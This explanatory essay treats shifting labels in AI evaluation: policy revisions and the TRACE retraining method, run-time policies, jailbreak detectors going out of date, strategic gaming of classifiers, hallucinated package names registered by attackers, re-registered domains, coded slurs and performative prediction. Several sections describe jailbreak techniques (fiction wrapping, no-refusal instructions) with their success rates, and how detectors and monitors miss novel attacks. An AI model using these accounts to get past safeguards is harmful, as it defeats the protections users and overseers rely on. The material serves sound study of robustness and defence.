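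The ratings that replies received in August 2025 are therefore five revisions old. It is harder to tell how many are now wrong, because OpenAI describes much of what it changed as clarification, and a clarified rule may call for the same responses as before. The notes do not give the share of requests whose right response changed, which a developer would need to bound the added error.

The rules and the model can also change on different days. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to better recognise and support people in distress. It added the related guidance on delusions and mania to the Model Spec, its written standard for model behaviour, on 27 October. A developer who compared September's error rate with November's, grading each month by the rules then in force, would see the combined effect of both changes.

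Laws usually take effect on a set date. An EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from 2 December 2026, so an image generator could break EU law on that day by doing what it did the day before. But a new law does not change the right response if other rules already required it. If the developer already forbade such images, for example, the generator should have been refusing to make them before the ban.

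### Sorting old judgments by a new policy

After a norm, law or policy changes, a developer can pay people to judge responses again. In *The Realignment Problem*, Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) propose a method called TRACE that reuses the old judgments instead. It is unrelated to a paper of the same name by Anjidani and co-authors on replacing one model with another. Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues published a revised version of their paper at a machine learning conference in 2026.

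The old judgments are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, the response a rater preferred (the old winner) and the response the rater rejected (the old loser). Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that when a new policy forbids the old winner, the old loser may break the policy too. Swapping the two and training the model to prefer the old loser may therefore teach it another forbidden response.

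One of their two simulated policy changes gives clear examples. The old policy had rules on four subjects. The new one keeps the rules on financial crime and intellectual property. It reverses the rule on personal attacks, so that the model must now give sharp, even confrontational criticism when a user asks for a critique. It tightens the rule on public health, so that the model must refuse even to describe homeopathic remedies, when before it only had to refuse specific medical advice. Consider three invented pairs:

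1. A user asks for a critique of a poem. The old winner is gentle and the old loser is blunt. Under the new policy the blunt response complies and the gentle one does not, so swapping them is right.
2. A user asks what homeopathy offers for a cough. The old winner describes some remedies in general terms and refers the user to a doctor. The old loser recommends a dose. The new policy forbids both, and swapping them would train the model to recommend doses.
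3. A user asks for help with a fake invoice. The old winner is a refusal, which is still right.

TRACE has a stronger language model read the new policy and judge the two responses separately. In the project's published code this judge is GPT-4o. Its verdicts sort the pairs into three groups:

| Old winner | Old loser | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the new policy | Complies | Invert |
| Violates the new policy | Violates it too | Punish both |
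| Complies | Complies or violates | Retain |

Training then starts from the existing model, with a different loss for each group. For a response y to prompt x, let a(y) measure how much more likely the model has become to write y since training began:

```
a(y) = log( p_now(y|x) / p_before(y|x) )

invert:   −log σ( β [ a(old loser) − a(old winner) ] )
punish:   −log σ( −β a(old winner) )  −  log σ( −β a(old loser) )
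retain:   KL( model before ‖ model now )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β is a positive constant
```

At the start, a(y) is 0 for every response, so the invert loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the old loser and halves that of the old winner. The difference in brackets is then log 4, σ is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. The punish loss falls as the two responses become less likely. The retain loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values and is zero if they haven't moved. It keeps the update from damaging behaviour that the new policy doesn't change.

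Punishing both responses discourages the model from writing them but doesn't teach it what to write instead. TRACE therefore has an option in which the judge writes a compliant response, and the model learns to prefer it to the previously chosen response.

The method also computes the direction in which a small batch of pairs relabelled under the new policy would move the model's parameters. It then weights each conflicting pair by how well its own update agrees with that direction. In the 2025 algorithm, a weight could be negative, which would have trained the model towards a response it was supposed to avoid. *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) sets negative weights to zero and corrects a printed condition that would have put the inverted pairs into the retained group as well.

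TRACE's sorting rule handles new prohibitions better than new permissions. Suppose the old policy required the model to refuse questions about anxiety, and the new one allows a helpful answer without requiring it. Both responses now comply, so TRACE puts the pair in the retained group, where the loss preserves the refusal. Sen Sharma and colleagues justify this in their conference slides by saying that such pairs contain no new preference. But a developer who relaxed a rule would want the model to learn that the helpful answer is now acceptable. TRACE teaches this only if the new policy makes the refusal a violation.

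### How well the retrained models followed the policy

The experiments used three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two sets of response pairs. One was a 20,000-pair sample of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that covers 19 kinds of harm. In the other, SynthValueBench, each pair has one GPT-4o response that obeys the old four-subject policy and one that breaks it. The researchers wrote the new policies themselves. The one for PKU-SafeRLHF ranks the harms in four tiers, makes exceptions for contexts such as education and therapy, and adds duties such as acknowledging uncertainty. No real law, norm or company policy had changed, so the results concern how well the method applies a given text and don't show how people's judgments shift when a real norm changes.

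Annotators saw three unlabelled responses to each prompt and picked the one that best followed the new policy. One response came from TRACE, one from U2A (an earlier method that mainly makes unwanted responses less likely), and one from a model that the researchers had fully retrained on relabelled pairs.

| Comparison | PKU-SafeRLHF | SynthValueBench |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE preferred to U2A | 81.8% | 85.3% |
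| Full retraining preferred to U2A | 87.1% | 92.4% |
| Full retraining preferred to TRACE | 68.2% | 74.6% |

The 2025 and 2026 versions give the same figures for TRACE against U2A and for full retraining against U2A. The 2025 version also compares full retraining with TRACE. The 2026 project page leaves out that comparison, although a third-party summary of the conference paper repeats it. The project page also states that TRACE closes 81.8% of the gap between U2A and full retraining, but that figure is how often annotators preferred TRACE to U2A on PKU-SafeRLHF. The 2025 table has them preferring U2A to TRACE 12.9% of the time on that dataset, which is probably a slip, since the 81.8% implies 18.2%, the number in the summary.

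More seriously, the 2025 text is inconsistent about what the researchers compared. In its description, TRACE starts from a model trained on the new policy and converts it back to the old one, yet the annotators judge responses by the new policy. The direction of the conversion is probably a mistake in the write-up, but the description is not enough to confirm this.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also had the judge model check each response against the new policy, because win rates don't measure how often a model complied. With 20,000 pairs, 70.7% of the retrained Llama model's responses complied, as did 71.8% of Gemma's, so about three in ten still broke the new policy. A simpler method, which trained on the same judge's labels without the sorting or the weights, reached 52.2% for Llama and 53.9% for Gemma. Removing only the sorting step from TRACE lowered the Llama figure to 58.1%, and removing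 only the weights lowered it to 62.8%.

These percentages depend on a judge that also produced the training labels. If GPT-4o misreads a clause, the model learns the misreading and the test rewards it. The researchers tested a milder problem by flipping some of the sorting labels at random:

| Labels flipped | Full retraining | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| 10% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 55.3% |
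| 20% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 54.7% |

Random flips tend to cancel out over many pairs, but a consistent misreading pushes every affected pair the same way. The table is still useful for comparing TRACE with full retraining. With correct labels, TRACE closed 14.4 points of the 18-point gap between U2A and full retraining, or 80%. But full retraining reached only 73.8%, and according to the project's code, its labels also came from GPT-4o, so the "gold standard" in this experiment was not based on new human judgments.

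Models retrained with TRACE were also easier to manipulate into breaking the new policy than fully retrained ones. When the researchers wrapped a harmful request in fiction, the attack succeeded 27.3% of the time against TRACE and 11.3% against full retraining. Adding an instruction not to refuse succeeded 19.7% and 12.8% of the time, respectively. A caption in the 2025 version calls TRACE's resilience "nearly indistinguishable" from full retraining's, which is inconsistent with these results. General ability declined little, with the largest loss being about four points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, after retraining on SynthValueBench.

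TRACE needs the original preference pairs, and their prompts must raise the subjects that the new policy covers. The September 2025 revision of the Model Spec added principles for agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending messages or changing files. Under these principles, an agent should stay within the scope that the user agreed to, and should minimise and disclose irreversible side effects. Pairs collected from ordinary chat contain few such cases, so sorting them again under the new rules would teach the model little about acting as an agent. Importance weighting fails for the same reason when no test case has the new context.

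### Supplying the rule at run time

A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and put the current rule in the prompt, so that the rule is part of the recorded context. This is faster than retraining, since replacing the text takes minutes, and it lets one model serve users under different rules at the same time, for example inside and outside the EU.

*Align on the Fly* (2023), an early study of the idea, calls its method On-the-fly Preference Optimization, although it doesn't change the model. The researchers collected 957,778 rules, nearly all of them Chinese laws and regulations. The rest came from school textbooks on morality, professional codes of conduct and a database of social norms. When a question arrives, a program converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the rules with the most similar lists, and gives them to the model with the question.

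The researchers tested 15 models on 5,122 multiple-choice questions and report that the method improved most of them. People had written or labelled 4,447 of the questions. GPT-4 wrote the other 675 from rules in the collection, and annotators removed the faulty ones. These include 411 questions on laws that the Chinese law exam does not cover, which come closest to a test on unfamiliar rules. But the collection contains the laws in force at one time. Good results on these questions therefore show that a model can use a rule it receives, not that its answer changes when the rule does.

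Later classifiers apply the same idea to moderation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a written policy along with the content to judge, so a platform can change its rules by editing the text. A developer has to test such a classifier on policies that differ from those in its training to find out whether it follows the text, and even then average accuracy can be misleading.

Suppose a platform's new policy agrees with the usual industry rules on 95% of messages. A classifier that ignores the policy and applies the usual rules will score 95%, so only the other 5% of messages show whether a classifier uses the policy. The developer can learn more by keeping each message fixed, reversing the clause that governs it, and counting how often the verdict reverses too. Ahmed and colleagues used a similar test for dates, and capable models failed it until the text stated when the old advice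 expired.

Even a model that uses a written policy has to interpret it. Researchers at OpenAI built a test in which one model grades another's responses against the Model Spec. They write that the Spec should in theory be enough for the grader, but they found that grading was more accurate when each prompt came with a short note on what compliance means in that case. For example, under the note for a request for a single haiku, anything besides one haiku fails. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts and notes, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. These notes are in effect new labels for the hard cases, and the researchers call their cost small.

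When a system is given the rule at run time, keeping it current means updating the text of the rule instead of the model. Someone has to notice that a law has changed, write the new version and remove the old one. Otherwise the system may apply a rule that is no longer in force, as happened when Ahmed and colleagues gave models outdated platform policies.

### Did the norm change, or was the old label wrong?

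So far, "the right response" has meant whatever the policy in force requires. On this policy view, a response that complied in August but breaks the rule in November has gone from right to wrong. Sen Sharma and colleagues take this position when they describe outdated responses as "not factually wrong, but merely misaligned with a new preference". On the alternative, the mistake view, the right response depends on something the policy is meant to capture, such as what actually helps the user, so a revised policy can show that the old label was always an error.

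The same error rates mean different things under the two views. Suppose raters marked 5% of a system's responses as errors under the old rules. Under the new rules, they still reject those and also reject 8% of the responses they had accepted, so the measured error rate is now 5% + 0.08 × 95% = 12.6%. On the policy view, the error rate was 5% until the revision and 12.6% afterwards, so this is concept shift. On the mistake view, the error rate was 12.6% from the start because the old test was too lenient, and P(Y|X) never changed.

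If the policy view is right, the old marks are still valid evidence of how the system performed under the old rules and how it would perform wherever those rules still apply. If the mistake view is right, the developer should correct the old marks before using them, and may owe something to the people who received the bad responses.

Some revisions fit one view much better than the other. The October 2025 guidance looks like a correction, because it was presumably never good for an assistant to confirm the delusions of someone in a manic episode. An age threshold looks like a convention, since no hidden fact makes a roleplay wrong the day before a user turns 18 and acceptable the day after. Default formatting is also a convention. The EU ban on intimate imagery involves both. The legal status of an image can change on 2 December, but anyone who thinks that making such images is wrong will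 think it was just as wrong on 1 December.

Records of old and new labels can't distinguish the two views, because both predict the same records. Later revisions may give a hint. If successive versions of a policy correct mistakes about a fixed standard, they should tend to change less over time and seldom return to a position that an earlier version abandoned. Frequent reversals would fit the policy view better, but they are weak evidence, since a company can also reverse itself because it made a new mistake.

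A label can also change when neither the norm nor anyone's considered opinion has changed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that the judgments used to train language models often don't record real preferences. They cite decades of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, formed one on the spot from contextual cues, or understood the same question differently. They argue that these failures are common in the value judgments that matter most for this training.

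A developer can measure how much of an apparent shift comes from labeling noise by having raters mark a sample of last year's responses again, once under the old policy and once under the new one. If 12% of the new-policy labels differ from last year's labels, and 7% of the old-policy labels do, then most of the 12% did not come from the revision. This method requires extra labels, and it doesn't settle whether the revision was a correction.

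### Should a system follow every revision?

If the policy view is right, a system should follow every revision, because the policy in force defines the right response. But then no policy could ever be wrong, which is hard to accept even for the Model Spec. OpenAI (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the goals in its overview. A rule could serve that goal and still produce a worse response for the user, and judging that response to be worse requires a standard outside the policy.

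If the mistake view is right, a system should follow only the revisions that are improvements. But someone has to decide which ones are, and the system's own judgment comes from its training. A model that rejected revisions conflicting with what it had learned would become what Sen Sharma and colleagues call a "digital fossil" of the values at the time of training. If many people consult the same few models about what is acceptable, norms that would otherwise have changed may last longer. That risk is a strong reason to let people revise a system's rules easily.

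A procedure that makes a model's policy easy to revise is also easy to abuse. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue in a position paper, which the newsletter arxiviq (2026) summarises in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, that methods for curating data, learning preferences and filtering outputs can serve state censorship. This applies to TRACE and to run-time policies, because both work the same way whether or not the new policy is better than the old one. Given a policy that bans criticism of the government, TRACE would sort the old pairs and retrain the model without any new human judgment.

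A published TRACE example shows why this choice matters. A user asks whether civil disobedience can ever be justified. Under the old policy, the model replies that it can't condone breaking the law in any circumstances. Under the new one, it discusses Gandhi and Martin Luther King and mentions that some of the laws they broke were later recognised as unjust. A system that took its standard entirely from the law in force would have had to side with those laws at the time, and would have been less useful to anyone trying to change them.

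A partial solution is to make some rules harder to change than others. Since September 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has ranked instructions, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline, and no instruction in a conversation can override the root rules. A company that builds on the model can revise its own policy, and the system should follow the revision as long as it doesn't conflict with a higher rule. This protects against a bad policy from a company or a user, but not from OpenAI, which added a new section at the root level six weeks after introducing that level.

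Protection against whoever writes the top-level rules has to come from people outside the system who can see what changed and object. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as part of making AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and the September 2025 revision drew on public input. It is unclear how much influence this gives the public, since OpenAI decides what to adopt. Still, because the revisions are published and dated, anyone can compare the old and new rules and ask why they changed. Many operators keep the policies in a model's prompt private, so users who notice that the same request now gets a different response can't tell whether the operator changed the rule or the provider changed the model.

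## Do adversaries change what an input means, or only which inputs arrive?

People who want to misuse a system can make a developer's test results useless in two ways, and they give no notice, unlike OpenAI, which publishes dated revisions of its Model Spec. They can send something the developer never tested, such as a new prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The right response to that prompt is to refuse, and would have been a year earlier, so P(Y|X) stays fixed while the mix of inputs changes. They can also change P(Y|X) by giving a new meaning to something the developer tested and correctly judged harmless, such as a word, a web address or a badge on an account.

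### New attacks with the same labels

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model past its safety training. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and did not update it afterward. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

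The researchers then retrained the detector on its own labels. Each week it labelled the new prompts, and they added these to the training data without checking the labels, then trained a new detector on everything collected so far. For comparison, they also retrained a detector each week on correct labels for every prompt. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period.

| Retraining | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 0.1% false alarms |
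|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, on the detector's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, on correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The detector's own labels were as useful as correct ones and cost nothing. This result depends on Piet and colleagues' stated assumption that p(x) and p(y) may change but p(y|x) "remains fixed, independent of time". They call the change in their data concept drift, but a changing mix of prompts with a fixed p(y|x) is covariate shift. Importance weights would not have helped, because a jailbreak that nobody had written in the first month has no test cases to weight.

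For jailbreaks, the assumption that a prompt's label stays the same over time is reasonable. A prompt that tries to extract instructions for a crime was as malicious in December as in February. The assumption would be less reasonable if "malicious" meant "works against the current model", because a provider could then change a prompt's label by updating the model. Piet and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the model behind the detector as fixed.

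### Why the detector could teach itself

Self-labelling gives a detector new inputs to train on but no new information about correct responses, since the detector produces every label itself. If this week's jailbreaks resemble last week's, the detector labels most of them correctly, and training on them prepares it for next week's, which may look quite different from the ones humans first labelled.

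The process works only if P(Y|X) stays fixed. If the correct label for a familiar kind of prompt changed, the detector would keep assigning the old label and then train on it, reinforcing the mistake. Like any method without fresh labels, it could not detect the change.

It also needs the inputs to change slowly compared with how often the detector is retrained. Piet and colleagues tested this by giving the detector only one week of correctly labelled data instead of a month. It could no longer reach a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining, and 4.5% with retraining every two months, the same as with no retraining. Detectors retrained on correct labels missed at most 0.4% at any of these intervals.

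The self-trained detector missed most jailbreaks when their style changed suddenly. The researchers generated jailbreaks with two automated tools whose output looks unlike anything in the dataset. Of the ones that got a harmful response from a model, the detector caught 10% for one tool and 14% for the other. A second monitor, which tests a suspicious prompt's effect rather than its wording, caught 51% and 79%. It replaces the harmful request inside the prompt with ten others that the model normally refuses, and flags the prompt if the responses cover at least five kinds of harm.

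Testing what a prompt does gives fresh evidence about the correct label without a human judge. That evidence is only as current as the monitor's definition of harm, which consists of the ten requests and a commercial moderation tool. If a new policy banned something the tool does not flag, the monitor would miss it.

The slow change in this dataset may partly come from how the researchers built it. They made 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing ten a day from 76 published ones, favoring those that were popular or gaining votes on a website, and attaching harmful requests to them. The same 76 texts therefore recur for months. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. An attacker trying to evade it would have a reason to change wording faster than the detector retrains, so the 0.3% is probably too optimistic for that case.

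### A badge that stops meaning anything

Now suppose the attackers change what a familiar input means. A platform has 2,000 accounts, of which 200 are abusive. Ten of the abusive accounts and 990 of the 1,800 harmless ones have a verification badge. The attackers then get 100 more of their existing accounts verified, and nothing else changes.

| | Abusive | Harmless | Abuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
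| Verified, before | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Not verified, before | 190 | 810 | 19% |
| Verified, after | 110 | 990 | 10% |
| Not verified, after | 90 | 810 | 10% |

The overall abuse rate stays at 10%, but the probability that a verified account is abusive rises from 1% to 10%, which violates the assumption behind covariate shift methods. The share of abusive accounts that have the badge also rises, from 10/200 = 5% to 110/200 = 55%, which violates the assumption behind label shift methods.

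A platform that applied either method would get a wrong answer. It can see without any labels that the share of verified accounts has gone from 50% to 55%. If it assumes covariate shift, it keeps the old abuse rates and applies them to the new mix:

```
0.55 × 1% + 0.45 × 19%  =  9.1%
```

This estimate is close to the true 10% only because two large errors nearly cancel. The method predicts 11 abusive accounts among the 1,100 verified ones, but there are 110, and it predicts 171 among the other 900, but there are 90.

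If the platform assumes label shift, it looks for the abuse rate a that would produce the observed share of verified accounts, given that 5% of abusive and 55% of harmless accounts used to have the badge:

```
0.05 a + 0.55 (1 − a)  =  0.55
                    a  =  0
```

The method estimates that the platform has no abusive accounts left. Attackers who verify their accounts raise the share of accounts with badges, and under the label shift assumption that share can rise only if the share of harmless users rises.

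After the change, the abuse rate is the same with and without the badge, so the badge no longer carries information about abuse, and reweighting cannot restore it. The platform needs other features or fresh labels. Labeling thirty randomly chosen verified accounts would probably be enough to detect the change. A sample of that size would contain two or more abusive accounts 82% of the time if the abuse rate among verified accounts were 10%, but only 4% of the time if it were still 1%.

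The sample has to include verified accounts, though. A platform that trusts its badge might send only unverified accounts to its reviewers. The reviewers would label everything correctly but still report that abuse had fallen from 19% to 10%.

### Strategic classification

No account in this example went from harmless to abusive. The attackers changed what the platform could observe about their accounts, while the accounts' true labels stayed the same. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, analyse this situation as a game between two players, whom they call Jury and Contestant:

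1. Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts or rejects each input.
2. Contestant has an original input x and may change it to another input, at a cost that both players know. Contestant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 1 from being rejected, so a change from rejection to acceptance is worthwhile if it costs less than 2.
3. Jury scores a point if the classifier's verdict on the changed input matches the true label of the original one.

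"Strategic Classification" opens with the example of a school that selects students by the number of books in their parents' home. This number predicts success at school, but parents who know the rule can buy books, and an attic full of unread books does not make a child a better student.

Jury can respond by raising the threshold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that children do well exactly when their home originally had more than 50 books, that each extra book costs 0.02, and that parents will therefore buy up to 99 books to get their child accepted. If the school accepts everyone with more than 50 books, every family can afford to qualify and the rule excludes nobody. If the school requires 150 books, a family that started with 51 will buy 99, but a family that started with 50 will not buy 100. The school then accepts exactly the right children, even though the number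 of books in a home no longer means what it did before.

With this solution, suitable families have to buy books they don't need. The school no longer needs a fixed relation between the observed number of books and success, but it does need to know what it costs families to change that number. If the price of a book fell to 0.01, every family could reach 150 and the rule would fail again.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal classifier when the cost of changing an input has a simple form, roughly the value of the new input minus the value of the old one. For arbitrary costs, even approximating the best classifier closely is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this negative result to classifiers that are only locally optimal, meaning no small change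 would improve them. It treats the game as one case of performative prediction, because people change their inputs in response to the published classifier.

The researchers also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated the cost of a change by the revenue the spammer would lose. Removing a link to malware, for example, is expensive because the message no longer serves its purpose. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one that ignored gaming, even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were only roughly right.

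This suggests that the platform should give weight to features that are hard for abusers to change. The badge was informative as long as abusers found it hard to get. Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the classifier secret is not a reliable substitute, since outsiders can often work out its rules from its decisions.

### Names that someone registers later

Software developers usually install packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code often suggest packages, and some of the packages they suggest do not exist. If somebody later publishes malicious code under one of those names, a developer who follows the model's advice will install it.

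Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models suggested did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. An invented name is more useful to an attacker if it keeps coming back. When the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did.

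Stronger models have since had rates at the lower end of that range. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. None of these models was the strongest by late 2026. The five had 104 invented names in common. Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters. Retrieving relevant text for the model before it answered lowered the average to 11.5%.

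An invented package name is a mistake whether or not anyone has registered it, so a test that counts invented names gives the same result before and after a registration. Registration changes the consequence of the mistake, because an install command that used to fail with an error now runs a stranger's code.

The correct response does change for a safeguard that looks up each name in the registry and blocks the ones it can't find. It blocks an unregistered name until an attacker registers it, and then lets it through. As with the verification badge, a registry listing used to be evidence that a suggestion was sound, and the attacker has obtained one. Spracklen and colleagues make the same point when they explain why comparing names with a list of known packages does not protect users.

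Churilov checked 2,282 invented package names about six months after the models had produced them. Someone had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%. At least one of the new packages contained malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some people who register such names are researchers trying to keep attackers out. Aikido, a security company, says that one of its researchers did this in January 2026, after AI agents had already begun trying to run a package that did not exist.

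If common and rare names are equally likely to be registered, these figures imply that about 0.04% of all package mentions (4% × 1.1%), or roughly one in 2,300, point to a name that somebody registered afterwards. The malicious share is smaller still. The estimate covers only six months, and it would be too low if attackers concentrated on the names that models repeat most often. Churilov found no sign that they did. None of 87 names that all five models invented had been registered, compared with 2 of 101 similar names that four models invented, even though the list of the 104 shared names had been accidentally public since April. But the sample was only big enough to reveal a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

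Models can also keep suggesting package names after those names have become dangerous. The five models suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed.

Churilov used the date a package first appeared to decide whether the package already existed when the model wrote its name or the model had invented the name. A safeguard could also use this date, treating a package as unproven if it is newer than the model's training data. This requires no human judgment of the package, but it would also stop some legitimate new packages and miss an old package whose owner had changed.

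### Addresses that change hands

The web address polyfill.io changed owners in February 2024, when a little-known company called Funnull bought it. The address hosted code that helped older browsers display modern pages, and visitors to sites that used the code loaded it from there automatically. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, was worried enough to set up its own copy of the code. By the time reports of malicious behaviour became widespread, more than 100,000 websites were loading code from the address, according to SecurityWeek. It also reports that Funnull had quickly deleted earlier posts about suspicious behaviour from the project's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The U.S. Treasury has since said that in 2024 Funnull bought a repository of code used by web developers and altered it to send visitors to scam and gambling sites.

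If a developer had asked an assistant in 2023 whether to load code from polyfill.io, "yes" would have been a reasonable answer. By the summer of 2024 it was a dangerous one, because the address had a new owner. The question, the address and the developer's own website had not changed, and the owner was the hidden context. A model trained on ten years of tutorials would have many recommendations of the address in its training data, much as training data contains an old medical guideline more often than its replacement.

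Security researchers studied this problem before language models became common. *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, by Miramirkhani and colleagues, describes how attackers re-register expired domains to exploit "residual trust", the trust that people and automatic processes such as software updates still place in the previous owner. *Domain-Z*, which covers six years, identified expired domains that were re-registered for malicious purposes, including 27,758 from public blacklists and 238,279 that malware had contacted. Records meant to prove ownership can also be out of date. Help Net Security's *Zombie linkages are keeping expired domains trusted for years* covers research from USC and the University of Twente, which found that some of the certificates browsers use to verify a website stay active after the domain has expired or passed to someone else.

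There is less evidence on how often language models send users to such addresses. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) found that four production models generated thousands of malicious web addresses, and that 2,029 malicious domains appeared in the output of all four. But these figures don't separate cases of concept shift, where the domain was harmless when the models' training text was written, from errors that a good test could have caught before deployment because the domain was malicious from the start.

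A change in a domain's ownership often leaves traces that a program can detect. *Domain-Z* presents an algorithm that flags possible ownership changes using records of how computers look up domain names. The flags don't show whether the new owner is honest, but developers can use them to decide which old judgments to check again.

### Words that acquire a coded meaning

Adversaries can give a word a new meaning, and no registry records the change. In 2016, after Google announced software to detect abusive comments, users of the message board 4chan began using the names of technology companies, including Google and Skype, in place of ethnic slurs. A filter trained on earlier messages would probably have treated those names as harmless, and in most messages they still were.

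Suppose a self-trained filter's training data contain 1,000 messages with a certain word, all harmless. A group then adopts the word as a code, which changes P(Y|X). Each week, 100 new messages with the word arrive, half of them hateful. If the filter classifies messages only by the word, it labels all 100 harmless and retrains on them. After ten weeks it has 2,000 examples labeled "harmless", although 500 of them are hateful. Its confidence has grown, while its error rate on new messages with the word has risen from zero to 50%.

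Correct labels would help, but less than they did for jailbreaks. If people labelled every new message and the filter retrained on all 2,000 examples, it would estimate that 25% of messages with the word are hateful, when the current figure is 50%. The 1,000 old labels were right when people assigned them, but now they pull the estimate down. Piet and colleagues could keep all their old data because a jailbreak from March was still a jailbreak in December. With a coded word, the filter does better if it drops the old messages, as Widmer and Kubat's programs did when they shortened their window of trusted examples.

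Correct labels are also hard to get, because a rater who doesn't know the code will mark a coded message as harmless. Collecting more ratings doesn't help if none of the raters know the code. The platform needs raters who know the community, or reports from the people the messages target.

Even an informed filter can't tell whether a message is hateful from the word alone. If half of the messages with the word are hateful, blocking or allowing all of them is wrong half the time. The filter needs more context, such as the rest of the conversation or the sender's earlier messages. If the platform starts to block the word, the group has a reason to drop it. The word may then return to its ordinary meaning, and a filter that still blocks it will remove harmless messages.

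## What if the system's own actions change the world it is judged in?

When a group stops using a coded word because a filter blocks it, the filter's own decisions have changed how that word should be classified.

Navigation services have the same problem. Suppose 2,000 drivers leave a concert at once. The main road takes 30 minutes however many people use it. A side road takes 15 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 drivers on it. A service trained on ordinary evenings predicts 15 minutes for the side road and sends everyone there, so the drive takes 35 minutes. The prediction was accurate on the test data but became wrong because drivers followed it.

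*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the subject, traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting is impossible because publishing a forecast changes what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ. If R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, its graph must meet the line where outcome equals forecast. The forecast at that point comes true after publication.

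In the concert example, R jumps from 35 minutes to 15 as the side road's forecast passes 30, because all the drivers take the side road if its forecast is under 30 minutes and none do if it is over 30. No forecast above or below 30 comes true. But if the service sent 1,500 drivers down the side road and the rest down the main road, both roads would take 30 minutes, and the service could truthfully announce that.

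### The data a model brings about

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper from which the survey takes its title, brought this kind of feedback into the theory of machine learning. Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. D(θ) is the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes once people are living with that model's predictions. The correct response Y here is the outcome that actually occurs. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

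```
PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ],    where Z = (X, Y) comes from D(θ)
```

Ordinary training minimises the loss on one fixed distribution. When the distribution is D(θ), which depends on the model, "the best model" can mean two things. A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

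Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, turn an example by Perdomo and colleagues into a story about loans. Applicants have a favourable record (x = 1) or an unfavourable one (x = −1). The bank's model predicts the probability of repayment, and the prediction itself affects repayment, for instance because a good rating brings a cheaper loan:

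```
predicted probability  =  1/2 + θx
actual probability     =  1/2 + μx + εθx

stable model:   θ = μ / (1 − ε)
optimal model:  θ = μ / (1 − 2ε)
```

Here μ is the effect of the record itself, ε is the strength of the model's influence, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The numbers below are for μ = ε = 0.2.

| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, favourable record | Actual repayment, favourable record | Performative risk |
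|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any model was in use | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

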